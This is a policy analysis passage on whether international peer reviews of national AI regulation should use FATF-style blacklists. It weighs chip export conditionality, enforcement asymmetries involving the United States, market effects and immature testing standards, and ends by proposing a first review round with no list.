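Some writers want an AI review to have consequences like FATF's. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led body to set AI standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) replied that voluntary standards are only suggestions, and cited FATF as a model of enforcement. A list like FATF's could name countries outside the group, which might discourage developers from moving there. FATF's experience suggests that some governments would pass laws quickly to stay off the list.

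Belfield would go further and bar states without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. This conditionality could be powerful, because many of the steps in making those chips each depend on only one to three companies worldwide. But governments would have to agree to withhold the chips, and their own companies would lose the sales.

The first argument against a list is that the easiest countries to put on it would be weaker states where little advanced AI development takes place. American support gives FATF's lists much of their force, but for AI the United States would be both the main enforcer and the country with the most to review. FATF's grey list currently includes no FATF members, and an AI list could turn out much the same.

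It is also unclear how the market would respond if a peer review of AI listed a country. A bank can usually send a payment through another country, but a company may have no good substitute for the best AI model. Even for FATF, researchers disagree about how much money leaves a listed country. A regulator that feared being listed would also have a strong reason to hide its failures from reviewers, who need to know about them.

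The methods are not ready either. FATF has a detailed standard to grade countries against, while the AI institutes finished their first guide to testing only in 2026. When the standards in the Council of Europe's corruption review were vague, delegates argued at length over what counted as good performance, and they would have argued longer if a bad grade had cost their country money.

A group that started now would do better to complete at least one round without a list. After that, it could name governments that refused a review or twice ignored the same major recommendation. Either would be much easier to prove than that a country's AI is unsafe. Other members could respond with extra checks before their own ministries bought AI systems from companies in the named countries.
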